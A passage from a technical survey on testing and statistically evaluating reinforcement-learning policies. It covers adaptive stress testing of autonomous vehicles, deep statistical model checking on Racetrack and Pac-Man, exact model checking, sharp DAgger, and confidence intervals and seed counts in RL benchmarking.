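- At each step, it receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose.
- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a fixed bonus.
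- If the run ends safely, it loses points in proportion to how far the system was from failing.

Maximising the sum of the disturbances' log-probabilities also maximises the product of their probabilities, so an adversary that maximises this reward searches for the most probable sequence of disturbances that causes a failure. Without the log-probabilities, it might find only absurd cases, such as a car that swerves into oncoming traffic at the last moment. Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and reported the near-collisions they found to its developers.

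The search may miss failures. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, point out that an adversary with no measure of how close it is to a failure may learn to choose only likely disturbances and never cause one. Without such a measure, their version found collisions with a pedestrian in scenarios where other reinforcement-learning methods had found none.

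Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried adaptive stress testing on a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. In their scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while noise distorts its perceived position. Ordinary simulation produced no collisions in 2,000 runs. After 1,000 training runs, the stress-testing adversary caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 test runs. The failures it found tended to follow the same pattern, a problem known as mode collapse.

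Warner and colleagues also tested diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains a generative model on the noise sequences that bring the truck closest to the other vehicle, samples new sequences from it, and repeats. This caused only 9 collisions in 300 runs, but the noise was more varied and much more probable. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision, so they attribute only the other five to the planner.

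*Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes a similar search for robot arms, which looks for small changes to an object's shape that make a policy fail at grasping it, inserting it or opening a drawer.

### From a failure to a failure rate

The 94.6% applies to noise that the adversary chose to cause collisions, so it does not estimate how often the truck would crash. The 2,000 ordinary runs without a collision put the crash rate below 0.15% at 95% confidence, under the noise model that Warner and colleagues specified. Likewise, an engineer can estimate a robot's failure rate from its failures on altered objects only if they know how often the robot will meet such objects.

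A search can prove that a policy sometimes fails, but it cannot prove that the policy never fails. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for search methods in general. The zero-failure bound applies to 30,000 random runs without a failure, but not to 30,000 adversarial attempts that find none, because those attempts may all have explored the same harmless region.

Uesato and colleagues describe the difference in terms of coverage, meaning that a method samples from all possible failures. This is different from the coverage of a confidence interval. A search succeeds once it finds one failure, even if it misses every other kind. Estimating the failure rate requires sampling every kind often enough; otherwise the estimate will usually be too low, as with the bridge.

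Choosing between policies can also require estimates of their failure rates. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy from different stages of training. In the ordinary evaluation, 36 of them never failed, so the results could not distinguish between those 36. With importance sampling, the researchers ranked them using far fewer runs and selected a policy that failed less than a third as often. The last version was not the most reliable, because reliability did not improve steadily during training.

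A repaired policy needs a new estimate, even if it now handles every failure the search found. Uesato and colleagues replayed every starting pose from which one of the five humanoid policies had fallen during training. The policy stayed upright each time but still fell from other poses.

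## Statistical model checking of neural-network policies

Deep statistical model checking (DSMC) estimates how often a trained network fails by running it many times inside a model of its task. The network chooses every action in a formal MDP, and DSMC samples the resulting Markov chain. Gros, Hermanns and colleagues first published the method in 2020. In *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (2022), they call it a straightforward extension of statistical model checking.

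They have in mind cases where one party trains the network and another, such as a certification authority, judges it. The judge models the task as an MDP and only needs to call the network. CORE-RL, the 2026 method for accepting or rejecting outside vendors' policies, addresses a similar situation.

### Running a network inside a formal model

Gros and colleagues added DSMC to modes, the statistical model checker of the Modest toolset. Each run works as follows:

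1. The simulator passes the current state of the MDP to the network.
2. The network returns an action.
3. If the MDP allows that action in that state, the simulator draws the next state from the transition probabilities.
4. If the MDP does not allow it, the run moves to an extra "stalled" state and stays there.
5. The run ends when the outcome is clear, for example because the car has crashed, or after 10,000 steps.

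The stalled state is necessary because a network can choose an illegal action. A Pac-Man network, for example, may have an output for each of the four directions even when a wall blocks one of them. The simulator could instead take the legal action with the highest score, but Gros and colleagues wanted to analyse the network itself, so they count an illegal choice as a fault. If the finished product will replace illegal actions with legal ones, the simulation should do the same, because otherwise the estimate is for a different policy.

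Stalling also affects which property to measure. A stalled car never crashes, so a network that stalls at the first step has a crash probability of 0. The problem shows up in its probability of reaching the goal, which is also 0.

The network's size and structure affect the method only through the time each call takes, which was between 1 and 4 milliseconds in the experiments below. The network must accept the MDP's state as input. A network that works from camera images would need another program to turn each state into an image, which Gros and colleagues leave to future work.

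### Racetrack

The test case is Racetrack, originally a pen-and-paper game. A car drives across a grid from a start line to a goal line and must not hit a wall. Its state consists of its position and velocity, each with a horizontal and a vertical part. At every step, the policy can change each part of the velocity by −1, 0 or +1, which gives nine actions. The track is slippery, so with a fixed probability, usually 20%, the action has no effect and the car keeps its old velocity.

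For example, a car at (10, 5) with velocity (2, 0) might try to add (1, −1). With probability 0.8 its velocity becomes (3, −1) and it moves to (13, 4). With probability 0.2 it moves to (12, 5) instead. If the path between the old and new positions crosses a wall, the car crashes.

The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each. Gros and colleagues trained them by deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a network learns to estimate the expected reward after each action. The reward for reaching the goal was 100 points, and the penalty for crashing was between 20 and 50 points. A discount factor of 0.99 per step encouraged short routes.

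They chose these numbers to make training work, not to reflect how bad a crash is. The networks learned to stand still or drive in circles when the penalty for crashing was larger, and to crash quickly when it was smaller. The tester wants to know how likely the car is to reach the goal and how likely it is to crash, and the return that training maximises is therefore only a substitute for these probabilities.

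### Maps of crash probability

DSMC can estimate these probabilities for any start state. Gros and colleagues ran the analysis from every open cell of a track, with the car starting at rest, and coloured each cell by the result. They required an error of at most 0.01 at 95% confidence.

The analysis covered the network with the highest return on each of three tracks. On the smallest track, the crash probability was below 0.1 from most cells, but relatively high in a left turn just before the goal. On the other two tracks, Barto-big and Ring, it was above 0.5 over large areas. The risk generally increased with distance from the goal. A single average over all start cells would have hidden this pattern.

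The 95% confidence level applies to each cell separately. On a track with 500 open cells, up to 25 values on average could be off by more than 0.01. By Hoeffding's inequality, a guarantee for all 500 cells at once would take 49,518 runs per cell instead of 18,445. The difference hardly matters for finding areas where the car crashes half the time, but it would matter if an engineer picked the worst cell and reported its value as a 95% bound.

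### A more slippery track

A tester can also change the MDP and keep the network. Gros and colleagues took a network trained on Barto-big with 20% of actions failing and ran it with 50% failing. This change is severe because the car needs much more room to brake. If it brakes at every step from a speed of 3 cells per step, it travels an average of 4.5 cells before stopping when 20% of actions fail, and 9 cells when 50% fail. A network that has learned to brake 6 cells before a wall will therefore often brake too late.

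A low success rate on the slippery track could mean that the network drives badly or that no policy could do much better. To find out which, Gros and colleagues removed the network and used mcsta, the exact model checker in the same toolset, to compute the highest possible probability of reaching the goal from each cell. Even the best policy could not always reach the goal. The network came close to the best policy only near the goal line and was much worse elsewhere, so they concluded that it failed the stress test.

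The comparison combines two causes of failure, imperfect training and training on a less slippery track. The best policy is optimal for a track where half of all actions fail, whereas the network was trained for one where a fifth fail. Some of the gap would remain even if training had found the optimal policy for the original track. Running that policy on the slippery track would show how much, which would help the tester decide whether to improve the training algorithm or train on slipperier tracks.

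### Higher return, worse at the start

The usual way to decide how long to train is to watch the return collected during training. On Barto-big, the return was highest after 90,000 episodes, slightly higher than after 70,000. DSMC showed that the average probability of reaching the goal had also risen. But the extra 20,000 episodes had made the network much worse in an area near the start of the track, where its probability of reaching the goal was now below 0.25.

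The average probability of reaching the goal over all start cells can rise while one area gets worse. Suppose the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.20 in an area that makes up 5% of the cells. This lowers the average by 3 percentage points. An improvement of 4 points in all the other cells raises it by 3.8, so the average still goes up. If the area that got worse is near the start line, where every real race begins, the network with the higher average reaches the goal less often in real races.

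The discount and the mild crash penalty can also give a less safe policy a higher expected return. Suppose one policy reaches the goal in 30 steps and crashes in 5% of runs, while another takes 20 steps and crashes in 10%. With a crash penalty of 50, and if crashes also happen on the last step, their expected returns are about 69.1 and 70.2. Training would therefore favor the faster policy, although it crashes twice as often.

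This gap arises from which start states each score covers and what it counts as success. It differs from the gap between per-decision loss and reward, because deep Q-learning has no expert to imitate and the learning curve already records returns from whole runs. The example covers one network at two stages of training, so it shows that such a reversal can happen but not how often.

### Always starting from the same line

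The starting position in training episodes can determine what a network learns. For most experiments, Gros and colleagues started each episode from a random cell, but they also trained a network on the Ring track by starting every episode on the start line. A car can drive round this track along the bottom or the top. The network happened to find the bottom route first and never learned to drive along the top.

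On this track, the network trained from the starting line first reached the goal after about 17,000 episodes. The network trained from random cells reached it soon after training began, because some of its episodes started close to the goal.

The two learning curves do not show which network is better, because the network trained from random cells starts some episodes near the goal. Those episodes are shorter, so the discount reduces their reward less, and that alone gives this network a higher return. The maps of goal probability use the same start cells for both networks and clearly show that one of them fails along the top.

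Whether this is a fault depends on how the network will be used. Mistakes along the top don't matter if every real run begins on the start line and follows the bottom route, just as the wrong cells in the lake don't matter if the robot never enters them, but they are serious if the car may have to start anywhere. The estimate is therefore meaningful only once the tester has chosen the start states.

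### How many runs each cell needs

The analysis took longest for half-trained networks, because their outcomes were mixed and the simulator had to do many more runs. Networks with little training crashed almost every time, and well-trained ones nearly always reached the goal, so a small number of runs was enough in both cases. Gros and colleagues call this an easy-hard-easy pattern.

The number of runs needed depends on the variance of a single result, p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. With the approximate normal interval, an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence requires about 750 runs when p is 0.02 or 0.98, and about 9,600 when it is 0.5. The pattern also appears within one track. Near the start line, a poor network was quicker to analyse than a good one because it nearly always failed. In the first bend, where the poor network sometimes got through, its analysis sometimes took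 ten times as long as the good network's, or longer.

Hoeffding's inequality would have required 18,445 runs in every cell. The number of runs varied from cell to cell, so modes must have used a stopping rule that depends on the results. Not all rules of this kind preserve the stated confidence. Gros and colleagues state the error and confidence they requested, but not which of the tool's methods they used. The true confidence may therefore be somewhat below 95%, but this could not produce differences as large as those between the maps.

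### Scaling to 150 million states

To test larger models, Gros and colleagues divided each cell of Barto-big into smaller ones. The original grid has 30 × 33 cells. At five times the resolution, the grid has 150 × 165 cells and the MDP has almost 150 million states. They trained and analysed five networks for each size.

The number of runs per cell hardly increased with track size, as theory predicts, and varied more between networks. The time per cell grew in proportion to track size, because a car needs more steps to cross a finer grid.

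But the number of cells also grew, to 25 times the original, and the whole study took 158,377 processing hours. A complete map requires a separate set of runs for each cell, so the total computing time depends on the size of the track. The runs are independent, so they are easy to divide among many computers.

The largest model has only slightly more than the 100 million states that Chakraborty and colleagues give as the limit for exact tools. The experiment shows that the computation required grows slowly up to this size, but it does not test models as large as Pac-Man's, where 10¹⁶ states make exact methods infeasible.

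### Exact checking of a trained network

Exact model checking can handle a neural policy if the chain induced by the policy is small enough. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, do this for stochastic policies, which many reinforcement-learning algorithms produce. Their program starts in the initial state, gets the action probabilities from the network, and adds every state that an action with nonzero probability could lead to. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear. The model checker Storm then computes the result from the induced chain.

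Like DSMC, this method treats the network as a black box, so the number of layers does not matter. Other exact methods analyse the weights themselves, which lets some of them cover continuous states or a whole region of start states at once. Gross and Spieker write that these methods scale poorly to large networks. Their own method requires discrete states, discrete actions and a policy without memory.

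They compared it with a shortcut that keeps only the most probable action in each state:

| Task and property | Actions included | States | Time | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: reaching the other side | Most probable | 123 | 2.5 s | 0.70 |
| Freeway: reaching the other side | All possible | 496 | 11 s | 0.70 |
| Avoidance: collision in under 100 steps | Most probable | 625 | 1.5 s | 0.84 |
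| Avoidance: collision in under 100 steps | All possible | 15,625 | 1,325 s | 0.84 |
| Crazy Climber: collision at any time | Most probable | 8,192 | 146 s | 0 |
| Crazy Climber: collision at any time | All possible | 40,960 | 1,313 s | 1 |

In Crazy Climber, a player climbs a wall while objects fall from above. The network never collides with an object if it always takes its most probable action, but it is certain to collide with one if it samples its actions from its probabilities.

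Such a large difference is possible because the property has no time limit. Suppose the random choices cause a collision only once in 10,000 steps on average. Simulated runs of 1,000 steps would put the probability of a collision at about 10%, and runs of 10,000 steps at about 63%. Both estimates would be correct for their run length, but a collision is certain over an unlimited run. An exact tool can calculate the probability for an unlimited run directly.

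The example also shows why a tester must settle on one rule for turning the network's outputs into actions. Engineers often let a network choose actions at random according to its output probabilities during training, then use its most probable action in the finished product. In Crazy Climber, testing one version gives no information about how the other performs.

Almost all the time goes into building the model. Building and checking 40,960 states of Crazy Climber took 0.4 seconds without a network and 1,313 seconds with one, or about 0.03 seconds per state. At that rate, a model with 150 million states would take about eight weeks, though a policy may reach only a small fraction of those states. A faster program could shorten this considerably, since the Racetrack networks needed only a few milliseconds per call.

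Exact checking may well need less computation than DSMC to evaluate a policy from every start cell of a small track. It calls the network once per state and then gives the values for all start cells at once. DSMC calls the network at every step of every run, so 5,000 runs of 20 steps each require 100,000 calls for a single start cell.

### Using the maps during training

Gros, Groß and colleagues (2023), in *DSMC Evaluation Stages*, interrupt training at regular intervals to map where the network fails and so needs more training, then use the map to guide the next phase. In their Racetrack experiments, they evaluate the network after every 10,000 training episodes, ten times in all, and end training after 110,000 episodes.

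At each evaluation, the program estimates a value E, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), for one representative start state in each region. In Racetrack, each cell is a region. E can be either the expected return or the probability of reaching the goal. A reward given only at the goal is usually too rare to learn from in a large model, so using the goal probability as E can bring the true objective into training without changing the reward.

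One version of the method changes where new episodes begin. If all regions were originally equally likely, the new probability of starting in a region is proportional to

1 − E + 0.2.

A region where the car reaches the goal with probability 0.25 gets a weight of 0.95, and one where it succeeds with probability 0.95 gets 0.25, so training uses the weaker region 3.8 times as often. Without the 0.2 added to each weight, the ratio would be 15, and training would never return to a region with a perfect score. The researchers added this constant after finding that it made training more stable and kept the network from forgetting what it had learned.

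The other version changes which past steps the network learns from and leaves the start states alone. Deep Q-learning stores past steps in a buffer and trains on random samples from it. In this version, steps from episodes that began in weak regions are more likely to be sampled.

With deep Q-learning on Racetrack, both versions made the return more even across the track, reducing its variance between start cells by up to about 40% compared with ordinary training. The average return also rose slightly, so the variance did not fall simply because the good cells got worse. When E was the probability of reaching the goal, that probability improved on two of the three tracks, especially in dead ends where the car has to turn round. It did not improve on Barto-big, which has a simpler layout.

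The results were less clear for other learning algorithms. An actor-critic method trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate how good those actions are. With this method, the car could reach the goal from only a small part of Maze, the most difficult of the three tracks, whether or not training included evaluation stages. In a second game, MiniGrid, one combination did slightly worse on average than ordinary training.

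The comparison has two weaknesses. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* reports the best of several training runs for each method, so some of the smaller differences may be due to luck. It also gives every method the same number of training episodes but does not count the runs used for evaluation. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating the probability of reaching the goal to within 0.05 at 95% confidence takes 738 runs per cell. On a track with 500 cells, ten evaluations would take 3.69 million runs, over 30 times the number of training episodes. A stopping rule that adapts to the results would need fewer, but a fair test would still give ordinary training the same total number of simulated steps.

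The method also needs a task with many possible start states. A later framework called RARE adds start states by restarting episodes from states that the network visited earlier. It also considers how far the current policy is from the best possible performance, so that training does not concentrate on states where no policy could do well. Scherer (2025), in a bachelor's thesis on RARE, notes that researchers had so far shown it to be effective only for discrete states.

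MoGym, a toolbox published in 2022, uses formal models both to train policies and to verify them. Gros and colleagues describe it as the most important work based on DSMC so far. Because training and verification share one model, the tester no longer has to check that the training simulator follows the same rules as the formal model, but any mistake in the shared model affects both the training and the test.

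### Sharp DAgger

The evaluation stages help a network that learns from rewards. Chakraborty and colleagues use simulation to improve a network that learns from an expert. Their algorithm, sharp DAgger, follows the same basic loop as DAgger but keeps only the states on which the network's answers are far from the expert's:

1. Train a network on an initial set of states for which the expert has scored every action.
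2. Let the network play a number of games.
3. In every state it visits, compare its scores for the actions with the expert's.
4. If the difference is at least ε, add the state and the expert's scores to the training data.
5. Train the network again on all the data.
6. Estimate the new policy's performance by simulation, and either stop or return to step 2.

The expert is a program, so it can score hundreds of thousands of states without human help. Chakraborty and colleagues call the selected states counterexamples because the network does not yet match the expert in them.

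In one Pac-Man experiment, the expert's score for a move was the highest probability of staying safe for the next 8 steps after making it. The program added a state to the training data if the network's score for any move was off by more than 0.2. This rule can add states in which the network already picks the right move. For example, if two moves have true scores of 0.95 and 0.40 and the network gives them 0.95 and 0.65, the network picks correctly, but the program still adds the state. The rule can also miss states in which the network picks the wrong move, as when the true scores are 0.95 and 0.90 and the network gives 0.88 and 0.92.

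The rule does limit how bad an undetected mistake can be. If every score is within 0.2 of the truth, the network's top-rated move is at most 0.4 worse than the best one. That is still a large loss for a single decision, so the limit mainly rules out the most disastrous choices.

### Imitating a perfect player and a good one

In Frozen Lake, an exact model checker can compute the best policy, so Chakraborty and colleagues could compare a network trained on perfect decisions with one trained on the imperfect decisions of Monte Carlo tree search. The training data contained 760,000 examples. They then tested both experts and both networks on 1,000 random layouts, with 100 games on each:

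| Expert | Expert's wins | Network's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Exact policy | 93% | 81% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 77% | 69% |

The network trained on the exact policy even beat the tree search. Chakraborty and colleagues see this as evidence that noise-free data helps. The results show that a better expert produced a better network, but not that noise made imitation harder. The network trained on the exact policy scored 12 percentage points below that policy, while the network trained on the tree search scored only 8 points below the search.

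The 12-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the 1,000 differences, gives a margin of error of 8.6 points at 95% confidence, so the true gap on new layouts of the same kind is at least 3 points. The bound is conservative, and the observed 12 points is a much better estimate of the true gap than 3.

### Results in Pac-Man

Pac-Man has too many states to solve exactly, so the expert was a combination of methods. Chakraborty and colleagues first trained a network to recognise safe moves. After five rounds of sharp DAgger, a player that followed this network stayed safe for 300 steps in 58% of games, compared with 70% for the model checker it imitated. The figure was only 18% for a network trained on the same number of randomly generated states (226,000).

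They then used the safety network inside Monte Carlo tree search. Calling the model checker just once per decision, for the immediate move, added about 8 seconds. The network took 3 milliseconds, so the search could use it at every point of its look-ahead. This version won 87% of its games, compared with 55% for plain tree search. Generating the data and training the network took 9,000 hours of computing time. The time saved by using the network instead of the model checker would equal this after about 4 million calls, or roughly 40,000 games.

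Finally, they trained another network to imitate the whole search, so it could play with almost no delay. After five rounds of sharp DAgger, it won 64% of its games. A network trained on the same amount of data, 515,000 random states, won 15%.

Chakraborty and colleagues ran each version of the tree search on 100 games but do not state how many games were used to calculate the 64% and the 15%. The difference between those two figures is so large that 30 games each would establish it. They also point out that 64% is higher than the 55% of plain tree search, but this difference is much less certain. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for 55 wins in 100 games runs from 45% to 65%, which includes 64%, so the two players may be equally good.

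The comparison with random states also does not isolate the effect of sharp DAgger's new step, which is selecting the visited states with large errors. Ordinary DAgger trains on all the states that the network visits. The advantage over random data might come entirely from using visited states, and the selection might add little. Separating the two effects would require a third network, trained by ordinary DAgger on the same amount of data.

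### The missing test losses

Chakraborty and colleagues claim that test loss can be a poor guide to reward, and their example is the Frozen Lake policy that is wrong in a single cell. They could have tested the claim directly in their experiments, because they trained with mean squared error and set aside 30% of each dataset for testing. But they report only win rates and safety rates, not test losses. Their results therefore show that imitation can lose a good deal of reward, but they don't show that test loss failed to predict it.

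The two Pac-Man networks would make an especially useful test. Each has a test set drawn from its own data. The network that won 15% of its games would be tested on random states like those it was trained on, and might predict the expert's scores for them quite accurately. The network that won 64% would be tested on many states where earlier versions had made errors, so its loss could be higher. In that case, picking the network with the lower test loss would mean picking the much worse player. Scoring both networks on the same states from real games would be fairer, and might rank them correctly.

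## How this differs from standard reinforcement-learning evaluation

Reinforcement-learning researchers also judge policies by running them. They pause training at regular intervals, let the current network play some evaluation runs and record the mean return. Plotting these means against the amount of training gives a learning curve. They repeat the training with several random seeds, which determine the network's initial weights and the random choices made during training, and average the results. If a benchmark has many tasks, they rescale the scores to average over tasks as well. On Atari games, for example, 0 usually stands for random play and 1 for an average human player.

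Standard reinforcement-learning evaluation already measures reward over whole simulated runs. With statistical model checking (SMC), the user chooses the precision first and computes the number of runs needed to reach it, whereas a learning curve uses a convenient number of runs and accepts the resulting precision. With ten evaluation runs per point, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that the estimated success rate is within 43 percentage points of the true rate, at 95% confidence. Even the Clopper-Pearson interval for eight successes in ten runs extends from 44% to 97%.

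The shaded band around a learning curve is rarely a sound bound on the true mean. It often shows one standard error on each side of the sample mean. With five normally distributed scores, such a band contains the true mean only 63% of the time. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) advises researchers to choose a confidence level instead of reporting standard errors.

A point on the curve may combine scores from more than one policy. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021), a typical and relatively safe practice is to average the scores of the final training episodes, but the network is still changing during those episodes. Other papers report the highest evaluation score reached at any point in training, which favours lucky results. When Agarwal and colleagues scored an algorithm called DER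 the way the developers of a rival, CURL, had scored CURL, DER came out far above CURL's published results, although the published comparison had put CURL ahead.

SMC also lets the tester choose a property, such as reaching the goal within 200 steps without a collision, and estimate its probability separately for each start state. Separate estimates can matter because a policy's return can rise while it gets worse from some states, as happened with the Racetrack network near the start line. A reinforcement-learning researcher could do all this with existing evaluation code. The more important difference is that most reinforcement-learning papers make claims about a training algorithm, while SMC evaluates one finished policy.

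### One policy or the algorithm that trained it

Suppose an engineer trains a policy once and it succeeds in 9,500 of 10,000 simulated runs. At 95% confidence, its true success rate is within 1.4 percentage points of 95%. Either of two training algorithms could have produced this policy. Algorithm A produces a policy with a 95% success rate for every seed. Algorithm B produces a policy with a 95% success rate for half of all seeds and a 5% success rate for the other half. The 10,000 runs look the same in both cases, but the expected success rate of the next trained policy is 95% with A and 50% with B.

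Running the same policy a million more times would not strengthen a claim about the algorithm, because all those runs come from one training seed and count as one observation. If that seed is good, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that at least 5% of seeds are good.

If an engineer trains with S seeds and runs each policy n times, the variance of the overall average is

σ²(seeds)/S + σ²(runs)/(S · n).

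The first term is the variance of the policies' true success rates, and n does not affect it. For algorithm B, the standard deviation between seeds is 0.45. Using all 10,000 runs on one seed therefore gives a standard error of 0.45, while using 100 runs on each of 100 seeds gives 0.045. The second plan uses the same number of simulated runs but requires 100 times as much training.

An engineer who wants to deploy the first policy doesn't need results from the other seeds. The 95% applies to that network, even if the algorithm usually fails. With algorithm B, the engineer could train several networks, keep the best and evaluate it on new runs. A published average of 50% over many seeds would poorly describe both kinds of policy that B produces.

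*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* also points out that a confidence interval for the mean over seeds narrows as seeds are added, however much the individual policies differ. Researchers who care about individual policies can report a tolerance interval, which contains a stated share of policies with a stated confidence. A simple one-sided version uses the worst observed score as its lower limit. With 95% confidence, at least 95% of future seeds will score at least as well as the worst of 59 seeds. With only five seeds, that share falls to 55%.

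The methods for success rates also apply to seeds if the engineer defines what counts as a successful training run. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), a training run succeeded if its policy reached a milestone, called Phase 2, in most evaluation runs. When all 50 seeds succeeded, the 95% Wilson interval for the probability that a new seed would succeed was 92.9% to 100%. Wilson intervals are unsound in general, but the Clopper-Pearson interval has the same lower limit here.

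### How much seeds differ

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm, TRPO, ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. They divided the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two averages looked like results from different algorithms, and a t-test across all of training gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016.

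This p-value should be read with caution, because ten seeds can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and a few of these splits will look striking by chance. The experiment therefore shows that results from five seeds can be badly misleading, but not how often they are. Five was a high number at the time. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) notes that every paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five or fewer.

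Even large differences were uncertain. On HalfCheetah, the algorithms DDPG and ACKTR had mean returns of 5,037 and 3,888, but their 95% intervals overlapped (3,664 to 6,574 and 2,288 to 5,131). Results also depended on the software. Three public implementations of TRPO, with the same network size and five seeds each, had mean returns of 1,939, 834 and 205, so a claim about TRPO is really about a particular program and its settings.

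A power calculation gives the number of seeds needed to detect a difference Δ between two algorithms. If the standard deviation between seeds is σ, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs about

15.7 · σ²/Δ²

seeds per algorithm. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on reinforcement learning for language models, measured a σ of about 5 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point gain then takes 16 seeds per version, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain 99. It points out that many published gains are about 2 points and that almost nobody trains with a hundred seeds.

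σ is itself uncertain when there are few seeds. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained every baseline algorithm with 20 seeds on eight tasks. The half-width of the 95% interval averaged about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, however, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three policies performed similarly by chance. On the hardest tasks, the half-width was still about 30% of the mean with 20 seeds, because training occasionally failed altogether.

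### Averaging over many games

Agarwal and colleagues studied what happens when researchers combine scores from many tasks. They used the Atari 100k benchmark, which gives an algorithm 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play, to learn each of 26 games. They trained five algorithms 100 times on every game and scored each trained policy by its average return over 100 evaluation runs. Most earlier papers had used three or five training runs per game, so Agarwal and colleagues repeatedly drew small samples from their own results to see what a paper with so few runs might have reported.

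The usual summary, the median of the 26 game averages, varied widely between samples and was biased. For the algorithm SPR, the expected median with five training runs differed from the median with 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's average improvement over a competitor. Reliably showing a 10% improvement took 100 training runs per game.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends the interquartile mean (IQM), which pools the scores from all games and training runs, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. For example, eight normalised scores might be 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 10. Their mean is 1.45, almost entirely because of the 10, while their IQM is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4)/4 = 0.25. The IQM is less sensitive to outliers than the mean, and it needs fewer training runs than the median to detect a given improvement.

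But the IQM also ignores the worst quarter of results. If the two zeros in the example fell to −5, the IQM would still be 0.25. It is therefore a reasonable summary of typical progress across games but a poor measure of safety, for which the conditional value-at-risk described earlier uses the low results that the IQM discards. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, chose the mean for a similar reason. They argue that a researcher who wants an algorithm to work reliably on every problem needs a measure that includes the low scores.

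### What a bootstrap over few seeds can promise

Agarwal and colleagues compute intervals for the IQM with a stratified bootstrap. For each game, the program randomly draws as many scores as there were training runs, with replacement, so some scores can appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the IQM of this sample and repeats the process thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results.

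"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" tests how often its 95% bootstrap confidence intervals contain the true score. It does this by training DER (Data-Efficient Rainbow), an Atari-playing agent, 200 times and treating the aggregate score from all 200 runs as the true one. Intervals from ten training runs per game had close to 95% coverage, but those from three were too narrow. Ten runs can be enough because the method combines results from 26 games, which gives it 260 scores.

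On a single task, a bootstrap average always lies between the lowest and highest observed scores, so a confidence interval built from such averages does too. Suppose the scores of different seeds follow a continuous distribution that is symmetric around its mean. With three seeds, there is a 1/4 chance that all the scores fall on the same side of the mean, in which case the interval misses it. The interval's coverage is therefore at most 75%, whatever level the researcher requested. With five seeds, the maximum is 93.75%, still below 95%.

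Confidence intervals computed from a few training seeds are much less reliable when training occasionally fails. If training fails for one seed in ten, a set of five seeds will all succeed 59% of the time. The interval is then computed only from the scores of successful policies and can lie entirely above the true mean.

Jordan and colleagues measured coverage on a larger scale. They ran eight algorithms on 14 environments, about 334,000 times for each combination, and drew 1,000 artificial experiments of each size from the results. The 95% bootstrap intervals needed 10 to 100 seeds per combination to become reliable, depending on how the study weighted the environments. With the weighting that needed only 10, the intervals were too wide to separate the algorithms. This does not contradict the result for DER, because Jordan and colleagues averaged all scores, including the low ones, and required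 the intervals for all eight algorithms to be correct at the same time.

Hoeffding's inequality is a sound alternative when each policy's score has known limits. It applies to training seeds just as it does to simulation runs, so estimating an algorithm's mean success rate to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence again takes 738 observations, but each observation is now a complete training run. Jordan and colleagues conclude that rigorous benchmarking often requires too much computation and that researchers should rely more on controlled experiments about how an algorithm works.

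Under current advice, intervals can be approximate, but results need some measure of uncertainty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed "an anecdote". It recommends bootstrap intervals when scores are skewed, and a correction for multiple comparisons when a paper compares many algorithms on many tasks.

### Evaluating a policy without a simulator

Sometimes an engineer has no simulator and cannot safely try a new policy, such as one that chooses medical treatments. If records exist of an earlier policy's actions and returns, off-policy evaluation can use them to estimate the new policy's expected reward.

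Let μ(a | s) now be the probability with which the earlier policy chose action a in state s, and π(a | s) the probability for the new one. Each recorded run receives a weight, the product over its steps of

π(a | s)/μ(a | s).

The estimate is the average of each run's weight times its return. This is importance sampling, as in the hairpin example, but here the two distributions differ in the policy instead of the tracks. The probability of a run is the product of its action probabilities and its transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio, and the engineer does not need to know them.

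Suppose a task has two steps, each with a choice between left and right. The earlier policy chose each direction half the time, and the new one goes right with probability 0.9. The records contain 100 runs:

| Actions | Recorded runs | Successes | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 25 | 20 | 1.8 · 1.8 = 3.24 |
| Right, left | 25 | 5 | 1.8 · 0.2 = 0.36 |
| Left, right | 25 | 5 | 0.2 · 1.8 = 0.36 |
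| Left, left | 25 | 5 | 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.04 |

The earlier policy succeeded in 35% of runs. The new policy's estimated success rate is (20 · 3.24 + 10 · 0.36 + 5 · 0.04)/100 = 0.686. The new policy goes right twice with probability 0.81, so a direct calculation gives the same value, 0.81 · 0.8 + 0.19 · 0.2 = 0.686.

The method fails if the earlier policy never took an action that the new one might take. This rules out most uses of expert demonstrations. If the expert always plays the same action in a given state, the weight of a recorded run is the probability that the learned policy would make all the expert's choices, which is the same product that appears in the log-loss bound. The estimate then leaves out any reward the policy earns when its choices differ from the expert's.

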